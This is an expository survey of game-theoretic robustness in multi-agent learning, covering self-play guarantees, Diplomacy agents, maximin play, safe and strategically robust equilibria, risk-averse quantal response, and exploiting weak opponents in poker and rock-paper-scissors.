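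In a two-player zero-sum game, δ and γ are both 0, and the bound gives the usual guarantee. In Offense-Defense, δ is 0 and γ is β, so the bound is 2β, which is exactly what player 0 can lose.

For some games the bound is useful only if the co-players have also learned sensible policies. MacQueen and Wright construct a card game called Bad Card, in which a dealer gives one of three players a bad card and the other two good ones. A player who stays in with the bad card wins β if both of the others fold and loses β otherwise. This payoff can't be a sum of separate effects from each opponent, because one opponent folding alone adds nothing, but both folding adds 2β.

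Bad Card therefore doesn't split into pairs, and MacQueen and Wright put its distance from a constant-sum polymatrix game at no more than β. But folding a good card is a dominated action, and once they remove such actions, the rest of the game splits into pairs exactly. A second version of the theorem uses this by measuring δ and γ only on policies that the players' learning algorithms can produce. It bounds vulnerability only against co-players trained by those algorithms, so it doesn't cover a co-player who folds good cards to help a friend.

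### Measurements in poker and a small cooperative game

MacQueen and Wright tested the second version on three-player Leduc poker, which has eight cards and two rounds of betting. They trained policies with CFR+, a self-play algorithm for games with hidden information that minimises regret at each decision point. They ran it 900 times, in 30 batches of 30 runs with different random starting points. For each batch, they used an optimisation program to search for a constant-sum polymatrix game that was close to Leduc poker and subgame stable for the policies in that batch.

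δ averaged about 0.009 and γ about 0.004, which for three players gives a bound of 2 × 0.004 + 2 × 0.009 = 0.026. MacQueen and Wright also measured vulnerability directly by playing the policies in each batch against one another. The bound was 1.89 to 3.05 times the measured vulnerability, and 2.51 times on average. The bound is therefore tight enough to be informative, and it shows that these policies lose very little when they play each other.

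However, the opponents in this test varied little. On a scale from 0 (identical play) to 1 (completely different play), the two most different sets of policies in a batch were only 0.21 to 0.26 apart. The most varied batch also had the highest vulnerability. Every policy came from the same algorithm, so the experiment provides little evidence about opponents trained in another way, and none about a player who sets out to harm one particular rival.

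The contrasting case is a toy version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see one another's cards but not their own. In the toy version, chance picks A or B, and only player 1 sees which. Player 1 then sends one of two signals, either of which can stand for either letter. If players 2 and 3 both choose the action that matches the letter, all three score 1. Otherwise, all score 0. In 30 self-play runs, some groups learned one code and some the other. When MacQueen and Wright mixed players from different groups, they found a vulnerability of about 1, the whole payoff.

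Here δ was 0.5 and γ about 0, which gives a bound of about 1. The paper's main text describes both numbers as much higher than in Leduc, but the detailed results show this only for δ. The optimisation program had produced an approximating game in which the payoff is 0.5 whatever anybody does, which is perfectly stable and has nothing to do with signalling.

The theorem already implies that a vulnerability of 1 requires a bound of at least 1, so toy Hanabi is more a check on the calculation than independent evidence. The example doesn't show that a high δ makes self-play unsafe. Bad Card has a positive δ counting every possible policy, but a δ of 0 once the dominated actions are removed.

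Programs based on self-play have beaten professionals at multiplayer Texas hold 'em without a theoretical guarantee that they would. MacQueen and Wright conjecture that good players, both human and machine, keep to a part of the game that is close to a subgame-stable constant-sum polymatrix game. The full game is too large for them to check this, so the extension from Leduc poker remains unproven. Even if the conjecture is true, it applies only to opponents who play well.

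### Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy provides evidence on a larger scale. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player wins by holding 18. Players write orders for their units and reveal them simultaneously. In the no-press variant they can't exchange messages, but they still need each other, because a unit can support another player's move. If nobody wins, a common scoring rule gives each player the square of its number of centres, divided by the sum of all players' squares. The scores always add to 1, so the game is constant-sum, and a player who does as well as the others gets 1/7, or 14.3%.

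Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained the agent DORA by self-play, without any human games. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible actions in a turn, so one neural network proposes candidates. Another estimates how good the resulting positions are. A no-regret algorithm then approximates an equilibrium among the candidates for the current turn, and both networks learn from the result. DORA also looks for better candidates by changing the orders given to a few neighbouring units.

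In a two-player version of the game, DORA beat top human players, with an average score of 78% after a statistical correction for luck. But an opponent trained specifically to exploit DORA won about 90% of its games, or 86% when DORA searched for extra candidate actions during play.

The seven-player results depended heavily on who the other players were. In the table below, SearchBot and DipNet are earlier programs that learned from human games. DipNet imitates human play, while SearchBot also looks one turn ahead.

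| Single agent | Six copies of | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DipNet | DORA | 0.0% |
| DORA | DORA from a second run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second run | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA did better than an equal share against the weaker DipNet, but slightly worse than that against SearchBot. A lone SearchBot among six DORAs did far worse. The two DORAs in the last two rows differ only in their random seed, so neither should be much stronger than the other, yet each did badly as the outsider. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that separate runs may reach different equilibria. A supporting order works only if it exactly matches the move it supports, so an agent that expects the wrong move gets no benefit from cooperating. The six copies can also coordinate with one another, which puts any outsider at a disadvantage.

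A year later, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, brought human data back into self-play. In their method, each simulated player i maximises

uᵢ(π) − λ · D(πᵢ, τᵢ)

where τᵢ is a policy that imitates human players and D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the player's own policy πᵢ is from it. A large λ keeps play close to human habits, while a small one lets the player pursue its score. The simulated players draw λ from a range of values, so they include both human-like players and more calculating ones. The finished agent, Diplodocus, models the others in this way but uses a small λ for its own moves.

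The researchers then ran a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants. Each game had one program and six people, who knew a program was playing but not which player it was. Two versions of Diplodocus scored 27% and 26% and ranked first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games. DORA scored 13% and ranked 32nd.

With standard errors of three to four percentage points, these results don't prove that Diplodocus was better than the best humans, as Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge. A simpler program, trained as a best response to imitated human play, scored 23%. DORA's 13% is close to an equal share, so it did about as well as the average player in these games. The gap between DORA and Diplodocus is clearer, and it supports the view that an agent needs some knowledge of human conventions to do well among people. But Diplodocus's score is an average over one group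 of players, not a guaranteed minimum. Designers have also tried to prepare agents for unfamiliar partners without human data.

### What maximin play gives up

An agent can still fall back on maximin play, which treats all its co-players as a single opponent trying only to minimise the agent's payoff. The minimax theorem applies to this imaginary two-player game whatever the real co-players want, so every finite game has a security level, which the agent can compute knowing only its own payoffs. But outside two-player zero-sum games, the policy that secures this level is often not an equilibrium policy, and it can earn the agent less than another policy would.

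A game from Hargreaves Heap and Seven shows how small the loss can be. The table gives the agent's payoffs, and the opponent's are the mirror image.

| Agent's action | Opponent plays x | Opponent plays y | Opponent plays z |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 42 | 32 | 0 |
| y | 30 | 28 | 28 |
| z | 46 | 12 | 12 |

In the only equilibrium, both players choose x half the time and y and z a quarter each, and both earn 29. The maximin policy is always to play y, which guarantees 28, and two maximin players earn exactly 28 each. Safety costs one point. Against an opponent who always plays z, the equilibrium policy earns only

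(1/2)·0 + (1/4)·28 + (1/4)·12 = 10

An opponent who does this still earns 29, because all three actions are equally good replies to the equilibrium policy. It can therefore reduce the agent's payoff by 19 points without reducing its own, which is impossible in a two-player zero-sum game.

In some games safety is free, because the equilibrium payoff equals the security level. John Harsanyi described an example in 1964:

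| | Column plays x | Column plays y |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays x | 3, 1 | 0, 2 |
| Row plays y | 1, 4 | 2, 0 |

In equilibrium, the row player chooses x with probability 4/5 and earns 1.5, but the same policy earns only 0.4 if the column player always plays y. The maximin policy chooses x with probability 1/4 and earns 1.5 whatever the column player does. The policies differ because the equilibrium probability makes the column player indifferent between its actions, and so depends on the column player's payoffs, while the maximin probability equalizes the row player's own result across the columns and depends only on the row player's payoffs. In a zero-sum game, this difference disappears because each player's payoffs determine the other's.

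The equilibria of a game don't determine how much payoff an agent gives up by playing safe. Suppose that in the three-action game above, the agent receives 1 less whenever the opponent plays x and 1 more whenever it plays y or z, and the opponent's payoffs change in the same way. The agent can't influence these amounts, so its best responses and the equilibrium stay the same, and it still receives 29 at equilibrium. But y now gives the agent 29 against every action, so it no longer gives up any payoff by playing safe. Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that such a change exists for any equilibrium of any finite two-player game.

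They mainly argue that maximin players don't generally do worse than equilibrium players. In another of their games, two equilibrium players earn 5.75 each and two maximin players earn 6.125 each. When a maximin player meets an equilibrium player, the maximin player earns 5.75 and the equilibrium player 5.625. Equilibrium requires only that no player can gain by being the only one to change policy, so an equilibrium can be poor for everyone. The maximin players' advantage survives small changes in the payoffs, and games of this kind exist whenever both players have at least two actions and one has at least three. But games in which equilibrium players do better are just as robust to such changes, so neither policy is better in general.

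Maximizing the guaranteed payoff sacrifices the most where players need to coordinate. If the matching game had ten actions instead of two, partners who agreed on one would still earn 1, while the most that a player could guarantee alone would be 1/10. In toy Hanabi, the other two players can always make the group fail, so every policy has a guaranteed minimum of 0 and is therefore a maximin policy, including one that ignores the signals. Much the same probably holds in Diplomacy, where six players who joined forces could presumably eliminate any seventh. In such games, a useful guarantee has to exclude some co-player behaviour, as the concepts between Nash equilibrium and maximin do.

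## Equilibrium concepts that allow for opponents who deviate

In equilibrium concepts between Nash equilibrium and maximin play, players still respond to one another, but each allows for co-players who deviate from their equilibrium strategies by a limited amount. The designer sets this limit with a single number, and its value can determine which policy the agent adopts.

### Safe equilibrium

Ganzfried (2022), in *Safe Equilibrium*, models an opponent who tries to hurt the agent with probability ε and otherwise acts in its own interest. In a two-player game, if the agent's policy is π, the opponent's policy is

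σ = ε·τ + (1 − ε)·ρ

where τ minimises the agent's payoff against π, and ρ is a best response to π. If π is also a best response to the mixture σ, the pair is an ε-safe equilibrium. With ε = 0 this is a Nash equilibrium, and with ε = 1 the agent's policy is a maximin policy. The definition also allows the agent itself to be malicious with some probability, but a designer would normally set that probability to zero.

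Since τ is the worst possible reply to π, the agent earns at least u(π, σ) against any opponent who plays ρ with probability 1 − ε and any strategy the rest of the time. No other policy guarantees more against these opponents, because σ is one of them and π is a best response to it.

Ganzfried proves that a safe equilibrium always exists by splitting each player in a two-player game into two, one who chooses the malicious part of the policy and one who chooses the rational part. Nash's existence theorem applies to the resulting four-player game. With more than two players, only the co-players are split. Each malicious co-player chooses its action while the others' policies stay fixed, so the guarantee doesn't cover harm that requires two co-players to act together.

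Computing a Nash equilibrium of a general-sum game is in PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution but no known fast method that works in every case. Ganzfried proves that a safe equilibrium is at least as hard to compute for any fixed ε below 1. The proof adds an action so bad for everyone that a rational player never takes it and a malicious one always does. The malicious part then affects all the rational player's options equally, so the rational parts form a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

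Small games can be solved in practice. An exact program took 0.7 seconds on average for two players with 20 actions each, but almost eight minutes for three players with five actions each. An approximate method solved three-player games with 25 actions each in under two seconds, with average errors of 0.06 to 0.09.

### The game of Chicken

In Chicken, two drivers approach a single-lane bridge from opposite ends. The first number in each cell is the agent's payoff.

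| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Agent swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Agent goes straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If the other driver goes straight with probability p, the agent earns −p by swerving and (1 − p) − 10p by going straight. These payoffs are equal at p = 0.1, so the game has a mixed equilibrium in which both drivers swerve with probability 0.9. It also has two pure equilibria, in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight. The table compares the agent's three equilibrium policies against the two extreme opponents.

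| Agent's policy | Opponent always swerves | Opponent never swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Always straight | 1 | −10 |
| Swerve with probability 0.9 | 0.1 | −1.9 |
| Always swerve (maximin) | 0 | −1 |

The −1.9 is 0.9·(−1) + 0.1·(−10). The mixed policy gets 0.1 more than always swerving in the better case and 0.9 less in the worse one.

Ganzfried finds that the mixed policy remains a safe equilibrium policy up to ε = 0.1, above which the agent should always swerve. A malicious driver always goes straight, since that hurts the agent whether the agent swerves or not. If ε is 0.05, a rational opponent can also go straight about 5% of the time, so the agent faces a driver going straight 10% of the time overall and is indifferent between swerving and going straight. The agent still swerves with probability 0.9, because that keeps the rational opponent indifferent too. Once ε exceeds 0.1, malicious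 drivers alone make the chance of going straight higher than 10%, and swerving is strictly better for the agent. A rational opponent who expects this also goes straight, so the agent earns −1.

Below ε = 0.1, even the most dangerous policy, always going straight, can be part of a safe equilibrium. If the opponent swerves except when malicious, then at ε = 0.05 the agent earns 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 by going straight and −0.05 by swerving.

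If a crash causes a loss of c instead of 10, the same calculation gives a threshold of 1/c, so with a loss of 100, swerving is the right choice from ε = 0.01. Ganzfried suggests larger values of ε in fields such as driving and national security, where mistakes kill people. But the payoffs should already include that harm, so raising ε for the same reason counts it twice.

A safe equilibrium policy can also differ from both the Nash and the maximin policy. In a security game, a defender protects one of three targets and an attacker chooses one to attack. The minimums below follow from Ganzfried's payoffs.

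| Defender's policy: probability of protecting each target | Range of ε | Guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Nash: 0.31, 0.47, 0.22 | 0 to 0.314 | −3.06 |
| Intermediate: 0.44, 0.37, 0.19 | 0.314 to 0.569 | −1.77 |
| Maximin: 0.61, 0.01, 0.37 | 0.569 to 1 | −0.96 |

It is hard to see what the defender gains from the intermediate policy in return for its lower minimum. The attacker's overall mix gives the defender −0.96 in both the Nash equilibrium and the intermediate one, and the maximin policy earns −0.96 against every attacker. The Nash and intermediate policies do better than this only if the attacker departs from that mix in the defender's favour.

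### Strategically robust equilibrium

Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues (2025), in *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport*, replace the malicious opponent with an ambiguity set around equilibrium play. Let B(σ, r) be the set of co-player behaviour within distance r of σ. Policies π\* form a strategically robust equilibrium if, for every player i,

πᵢ\* maximises, over πᵢ, the quantity min over σ in B(π₋ᵢ\*, r) of uᵢ(πᵢ, σ)

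where π₋ᵢ\* stands for the policies of the other players. Each player chooses the policy with the best worst case over the set. The set is centred on what the others actually do in equilibrium, so everyone's choices have to fit together, as in a Nash equilibrium.

The distance between policies comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving material with the least work. Each policy is treated as a set of piles of probability, one for each action, and the distance is the least work needed to turn one policy's piles into the other's. If all actions are a distance of 1 apart, this equals the amount of probability moved, so "always wait" and "wait nine times in ten" are 0.1 apart. A designer can also place similar actions closer together, so that switching between them counts as a smaller deviation.

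When the radius r is 0, the definition gives Nash equilibrium, and when r is large enough to include all behaviour, it gives maximin play. For values in between, each player is guaranteed a minimum payoff against any behaviour in the set, including joint deviations by several co-players. Lanzetti and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium exists under the usual conditions for a mixed Nash equilibrium: action sets are either finite, or closed and bounded with continuous payoffs.

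The set contains infinitely many policies, but the worst one is easy to find because the minimum over the set equals

max over λ ≥ 0 of [ −λr + Σₐ π₋ᵢ\*(a) · min over b of { uᵢ(πᵢ, b) + λ·d(a, b) } ]

Here an imaginary adversary can replace each expected action a with any action b, at a penalty of λ per unit of the distance d(a, b). Finding a robust best response becomes a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. Lanzetti and colleagues use this to show that finding an approximate strategically robust equilibrium also belongs to PPAD, so in this sense it is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium. They conjecture that a larger radius could make the problem easier.

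They also argue that safe equilibrium offers no robustness to play outside the equilibrium. This seems too strong for two players, since a safe equilibrium policy has the best guarantee against every opponent who plays ρ with probability 1 − ε. If any two different actions are distance 1 apart, these opponents lie within distance ε of ρ. The ball of radius ε around ρ also contains opponents who stop playing exactly the actions that suit the agent, so robustness to the whole ball protects against more opponents. The ball also covers co-players who coordinate.

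### The vehicle and the family

Lanzetti and colleagues illustrate the concept with an autonomous vehicle approaching a father and daughter who want to cross the road. The vehicle can maintain its speed, decelerate or stop, and the family can wait or cross. A collision at full speed reduces the vehicle's payoff by 50 and the family's by 100. The game has one mixed and two pure Nash equilibria. In one pure equilibrium the vehicle maintains its speed while the family waits, and in the other it stops while they cross. If both sides play maximin, the vehicle stops and the family waits, so neither proceeds.

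None of these has the vehicle slow down while the family waits. To see how this becomes an equilibrium, let m be the vehicle's payoff for passing at full speed while the family waits, and d its slightly smaller payoff for passing slowly. Let k be the cost of a collision at low speed, which is well below 50. A vehicle that expects the family to wait, but allows for them to cross with probability up to r, compares these worst cases:

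- Maintain: (1 − r)m − 50r
- Decelerate: (1 − r)d − kr
- Stop: 0

At r = 0, the vehicle's best choice is to maintain speed, because m exceeds d. As r grows, the value of maintaining speed falls much faster than the value of decelerating, so decelerating becomes the better choice at r = 0.03. Stopping becomes better than decelerating only at about r = 0.65. The family has to allow for a vehicle that fails to stop. At r = 0.11 they are no longer willing to cross, and the equilibrium in which they cross disappears. From 0.11 to 0.65, the only strategically robust equilibrium is for the vehicle to decelerate and the family to wait. From 0.66, both sides play maximin, so the vehicle stops, the family waits, and neither proceeds.

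Decelerating has a slightly lower payoff than maintaining speed if the family always waits. Once 3% of pedestrians cross, decelerating has a higher average payoff, and its payoff varies less. Lanzetti and colleagues suggest that most human drivers would also decelerate, although they don't test this.

The guarantee covers families who usually wait. A family that follows the other convention and always crosses is at distance 1 from "always wait", far outside the set, and the vehicle loses k every time. A larger radius can eliminate the competing equilibrium in theory, but this doesn't help if the pedestrians never learned the remaining one.

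### Quantal response equilibrium

An older approach treats mistakes as a normal part of play. In a quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, players choose better actions more often but take every action with some probability. In the common logit form, the probability that a player takes action a is proportional to

exp(u(a, σ)/η)

where σ is the other players' equally noisy policy and η is the noise level. As η approaches zero, play approaches a Nash equilibrium. As η grows, the player comes closer to choosing at random.

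A player in this equilibrium maximises its average payoff over the errors the model predicts others will make, with no allowance for more frequent or more harmful ones. It also makes errors itself. A driver in Chicken who chooses at random earns (−1 − 10)/2 = −5.5 against somebody who never swerves, far worse than the −1.9 of the mixed Nash policy. More noise can therefore lower a player's guaranteed minimum payoff, whereas a larger radius in a strategically robust equilibrium moves play towards maximin.

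### Adding risk aversion

Eric Mazumdar and colleagues combined quantal response with protection against a worst case. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, use their concept, the risk-averse quantal response equilibrium. If a player expects the others to follow σ, it values a policy π at

V(π, σ) = min over p of [ u(π, p) + (1/τ)·KL(p, σ) ]

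The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the measure that kept Diplodocus close to human play in Diplomacy. An imaginary adversary can choose any behaviour p for the co-players but pays a penalty for moving away from σ. If the risk parameter τ is small, the penalty is high and V is close to the average payoff. If τ is large, the adversary can move further. The player then maximises

V(π, σ) + η·H(π)

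where H is the entropy of its policy, which is highest when the policy spreads its probability evenly. This second term produces the noise of quantal response.

There is no sharp boundary between the behaviour this covers and the behaviour it doesn't. Rearranging the definition gives

u(π, p) ≥ V(π, σ) − (1/τ)·KL(p, σ)

for any p, so the guaranteed payoff falls gradually as co-players move away from σ.

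However, the guarantee doesn't cover deviations to actions that σ never takes. The divergence is the sum over actions of p(a)·log(p(a)/σ(a)), which is infinite if p includes such an action. Suppose there is no entropy term and the family in the vehicle game always waits. The adversary can't make them cross, because the divergence would be infinite, so maintaining full speed looks safe however risk-averse the vehicle is. Lanzetti and colleagues rejected KL divergence for measuring their sets for this reason.

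Entropy solves the problem by giving every action some probability, and a calculation for Chicken shows how much this matters. The minimum in V works out to

V(π, σ) = −(1/τ)·log Σₐ σ(a)·exp(−τ·u(π, a))

The table gives the value of going straight when τ = 1.

| Probability that the other driver goes straight | Average payoff | Risk-averse value V |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
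| 1 in 1,000 | 0.99 | −3.11 |

Swerving is worth about 0 in every row. The agent swerves when the dangerous action has a probability of one in a thousand, but not when the probability is one in a million. The protection therefore depends on how much probability the entropy term gives to the dangerous action, as well as on τ.

According to Qu and colleagues, the concept becomes Nash equilibrium as τ and η both approach zero, quantal response equilibrium as only τ does, and maximin play as η approaches zero and τ grows without limit. In the maximin case, removing the entropy entirely before raising τ brings back the problem of missing actions.

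This equilibrium exists in finite games for the same reason a Nash equilibrium does, because each player's objective is continuous in everyone's policies and concave in the player's own. With enough risk aversion and entropy, it is also easier to compute than a Nash equilibrium. Mazumdar and colleagues gave each player a separate adversary, which turns an n-player game into a 2n-player game, and showed that no-regret learning in the larger game finds the equilibrium. The training algorithm SRPO uses the same adversaries with neural networks.

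### A common form for the robust concepts

In 2026, Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues showed in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* how this concept relates to robust optimisation over opponent strategies. They replace the KL term with any convex penalty on the adversary. If the penalty is zero inside a chosen set and infinite outside it, the adversary picks the worst behaviour in the set. A strategically robust equilibrium is the special case of this risk-sensitive family in which the set is an optimal-transport ball and there is no entropy term.

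The reverse is not true, because no fixed set can reproduce the KL penalty. If all payoffs double, the worst average over a fixed set also doubles, but the value under the KL penalty does not. With τ = 1, a player who faces an even chance of losing 0 or 1 values this as a loss of 0.62. If the possible loss is 2 instead of 1, the player values it as a loss of 1.43, more than twice as much. A designer who measures payoffs in cents instead of dollars therefore has to change τ to keep the same policy, but does not have to change the radius.

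The connection doesn't transfer every useful property. Gonzales and colleagues prove that small errors in estimated payoffs cause only proportionally small changes in the risk-sensitive policy, whereas such errors can change a Nash policy abruptly. For example, if two players each earn 1 when both choose a and slightly less when both choose b, common selection rules pick a, but an estimate that puts the payoff for b slightly above 1 makes them pick b. The stability proof assumes strongly convex penalties, so it doesn't cover a penalty that jumps from zero to infinity.

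Gonzales and colleagues also describe the risk-sensitive equilibrium as unique, but it is unique only if the players are risk-averse enough. Qu and colleagues give an example with three equilibria at low risk aversion, which merge into one as the players become more risk-averse.

### Can robustness raise everyone's payoff?

A single decision-maker who prepares for the worst normally gives up some average payoff. In games, a player's caution also changes what the other players do, and Lanzetti and colleagues report several cases in which caution made all players better off. One is an inspection game between a worker and an employer, with the worker's payoff listed first.

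| | Employer inspects | Employer doesn't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Worker shirks | 0, −5 | 10, −10 |
| Worker works | 5, 0 | 5, 5 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, the worker shirks half the time and the employer inspects half the time. The worker earns 5 and the employer −2.5. If both have a radius of 1/4, the employer cautiously adds 1/4 to the rate of shirking it expects. It would then always inspect if the worker shirked half the time, so the worker can shirk only a quarter of the time to keep the employer indifferent. By the same reasoning, the employer inspects only a quarter of the time. Both now earn more, with the worker getting 5.625 and the employer 0.625.

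Competition between firms gives a similar result. Suppose two firms each earn 12 minus their combined output on every unit they sell. In the Nash equilibrium, each makes 4 units and earns 16. Lanzetti and colleagues show that a firm guarding against extra output from its rival behaves as if its own costs were higher. With a radius of 3, each firm makes 3 units and earns 18, the same as if they fixed prices together. With a radius of 9, each makes 1 unit and earns 10. The firms gain from moderate caution, but their customers, who aren't players in this game, get fewer goods at a higher price.

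Qu and colleagues prove what they call a "free-lunch" theorem for a class of games in which players share a reward but each has a penalty for its own effort. The shared reward always rises with risk aversion, as long as the equilibrium is well defined. The players' final payoffs need not rise, because the theorem leaves out the effort penalties. In one example, two robots push an object towards a target, and each has half the square of its own force deducted from its payoff. If the target needs a total force of 30, risk-neutral robots push with 10 each and receive −100 each, apart from a constant due to noise. Moderate risk aversion raises each robot's force to 12 and its payoff to −90. With greater risk aversion, each pushes with 15 and the object reaches the target exactly, but each robot's payoff falls to −112.5.

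Their second theorem concerns free-riding, where one player leaves the effort to the other. In such symmetric two-player games, sufficient risk aversion rules out any given level of free-riding, because a cautious free-rider has to allow for the other player stopping work. But free-riding can be efficient. Suppose a public good is worth 1 to each player if at least one contributes, and contributing reduces a player's payoff by 0.4. A contributor and a free-rider get 0.6 and 1, for a total of 1.6, while two contributors get a total of only 1.2. Contributing has an advantage when partners change, because two free-riders who meet get nothing.

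In other games, robustness brings no gain. In two-player zero-sum games, the strategically robust policies are the Nash policies at any radius, so the payoff stays the same. Qu and colleagues found that their risk-averse agents earned slightly less with their training partners in Tag, in which two chasers pursue a runner.

The loss was much larger in Stag Hunt, which Gonzales and colleagues used as a test. Two players earn 4 each for hunting a stag together, a player who hunts one alone earns 0, and hunting a hare always pays 2. In a grid version with repeated encounters, the most risk-averse agents settled on hares and earned team returns of about 20, while the least risk-averse hunted stags and earned close to 60. The hare hunters kept a larger percentage of their payoff when a partner behaved erratically, but their payoff was much smaller to begin with.

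### Changed environments and changed co-players

Researchers also use "distributionally robust" to describe protection against changes in the environment. A Markov game has many steps, and at each one the players' actions and chance together determine the next situation. In a distributionally robust Markov game, the ambiguity set contains different rules for how one situation leads to the next. For a self-driving car, one of these rules could describe braking on a wet road, where the car takes longer to stop. The set does not cover a pedestrian who steps out unexpectedly, because that is a change in a co-player's policy.

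Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction*, define equilibria for games with uncertain environments. In a robust Nash equilibrium, no player can improve its worst-case expected return over a set of possible environments by changing only its own policy. Each player is guaranteed at least this return if the real environment is in the set and the other players follow their equilibrium policies. They point out that a small disturbance to one agent can change its behaviour and cause the others to react, but their definition still evaluates a fixed joint policy.

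Learning such a policy from experience alone can be impossible. The worst environment in the set may lead to situations that never occur in training, so the agents get no data about those situations. Farhat and colleagues construct a game in which this makes every algorithm's total shortfall grow in proportion to the number of training episodes. Defining the set with KL divergence avoids this problem by excluding any environment with a transition that has zero probability in training, but the agents then have no protection against those transitions.

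Gonzales and colleagues include risk from the environment and risk from co-players in one model but keep them separate, because the environment's rules stay fixed while co-players' strategies can change over time. A designer who needs protection against both has to specify two sets or two penalties, one for each risk.

### Choosing how much deviation to allow

Nobody has settled who should choose ε, the radius or the risk parameter, or what evidence they should use. Ganzfried would base ε on prior beliefs about the opponent and knowledge of the field. Lanzetti and colleagues leave the radius to be tuned for each application, and Qu and colleagues try a range of risk parameters in experiments. The direction of the scale can also cause confusion, since a larger τ means more risk aversion in Gonzales and colleagues' theory, but the agents with the smallest τ are the most risk-averse in their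 experiments.

In some cases, a manufacturer could use data to set the radius, by counting how often pedestrians step out in front of a vehicle and choosing a value above that rate. But the rate may change once pedestrians learn how the vehicle behaves, and a hostile opponent has no reason to stay within past limits. The people affected may also disagree about the radius. In the vehicle game, a passenger in a hurry benefits from a radius below 0.03, while the family would suffer more in a collision.

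The table below also includes correlated equilibrium, in which a trusted device randomly draws a joint plan and privately recommends an action to each player, and no player can gain by switching from any recommended action to another. Except for maximin play, the entries apply outside two-player zero-sum games.

| Concept | Assumption about co-players | Guarantee | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | They keep to their equilibrium part | None if they deviate | No known fast method in general |
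| Correlated equilibrium | They follow the recommendations | None if they ignore them | A linear program in the size of the payoff table, plus a coordinating device |
| Quantal response equilibrium | They err at the predicted rates | None if errors are more frequent or more harmful | With little noise, as hard as an approximate Nash equilibrium; the agent also errs |
| Maximin | They may do anything | The highest possible minimum | A linear program; can lose most of the gains from coordination |
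| Safe equilibrium | Each is malicious with probability ε and otherwise rational | With one opponent, the equilibrium payoff if it keeps to its rational part with probability 1 − ε | At least as hard as Nash equilibrium |
| Strategically robust equilibrium | They stay within distance r of equilibrium play | The worst payoff within that distance | No harder than Nash equilibrium; a large radius can cause gridlock |
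| Risk-averse quantal response equilibrium | Larger deviations from noisy equilibrium play are less plausible | A minimum that falls as KL divergence grows | No-regret learning finds it if risk aversion and entropy are high enough; can lead to a worse convention |

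## Exploiting weak opponents while keeping a guaranteed minimum

An agent that plays the same opponent many times can adjust its level of caution as it observes how the opponent plays. In rock-paper-scissors, equilibrium play gains nothing on average from an opponent who always plays rock. To do better, the agent has to predict the opponent's next move from past moves, and the prediction may be wrong.

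### What a wrong model costs

The simplest approach is to build a model of the opponent's policy and play a best response to that model. Ganzfried and Sun (2016), in *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games*, give several reasons why the model can be wrong. The opponent may improve or adapt. It may start cautiously to deceive the agent and then turn aggressive. Over a few hands of cards, luck can also make an ordinary player look cautious.

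In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (2007), Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling measured the damage in two-player limit Texas hold'em, where bet sizes are fixed. They recorded how often each of seven programs took each action, typically over five million hands, and computed a best response to each record in a simplified version of the game. The table shows some of the results in thousandths of a small bet per hand; for comparison, a player who always folds loses 750.

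| Policy | Against PsOpti4 | Against A60 | Against A80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to PsOpti4 | 137 | −227 | −231 |
| Best response to A60 | −442 | 2,170 | −701 |
| Best response to A80 | −312 | −557 | 1,048 |
| Near-equilibrium policy | 36 | 93 | 41 |

Each response beats the opponent it targets but loses to the other two. All six responses to other opponents lost even to A60, a very weak program.

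Small errors in the opponent model do less harm. Ganzfried and Sun prove that if the opponent has N actions, payoffs lie between −M and M, and the model misstates each action's probability by less than δ, then the agent's payoff differs from the predicted one by less than MNδ. In rock-paper-scissors with δ = 0.02, the bound is 0.06. They therefore consider it too conservative to plan for a fully hostile opponent when the agent is fairly confident in its model. The bound does not help against an opponent who switches to a new policy, because the model's error is then large.

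Allowing for several possible opponents doesn't make a best response safe either. Ganzfried and Sun show that the agent's expected payoff against several possible strategies is the same as its expected payoff against their probability-weighted average. Suppose the agent believes the opponent always plays rock, with 60% probability, or always plays scissors, with 40%. The best response to the average is always to play rock, which loses every round to an opponent who always plays paper.

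### Getting more from a permitted loss

A designer can instead limit how much the agent may lose. Suppose the agent suspects that its opponent always plays rock, and the designer permits an expected loss of 0.1 per round if the suspicion is wrong. The third row of the table shows a better method than the obvious one of playing the equilibrium policy 90% of the time and paper the other 10%.

| Probability of rock, paper, scissors | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
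|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium: 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixture: 0.300, 0.400, 0.300 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Best policy: 0.333, 0.433, 0.233 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Always paper: 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The mixture loses the full permitted amount against scissors but nothing against paper. The better policy moves probability from scissors to paper, which loses 0.1 on average against both scissors and paper but doubles the gain against rock.

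No policy can do better within this limit. Let r, p and s be the agent's probabilities of playing rock, paper and scissors. The agent loses p − r on average against scissors and r − s against paper, and neither loss may exceed 0.1. The two losses add up to p − s, which is the agent's average gain against rock, so that gain is at most 0.2.

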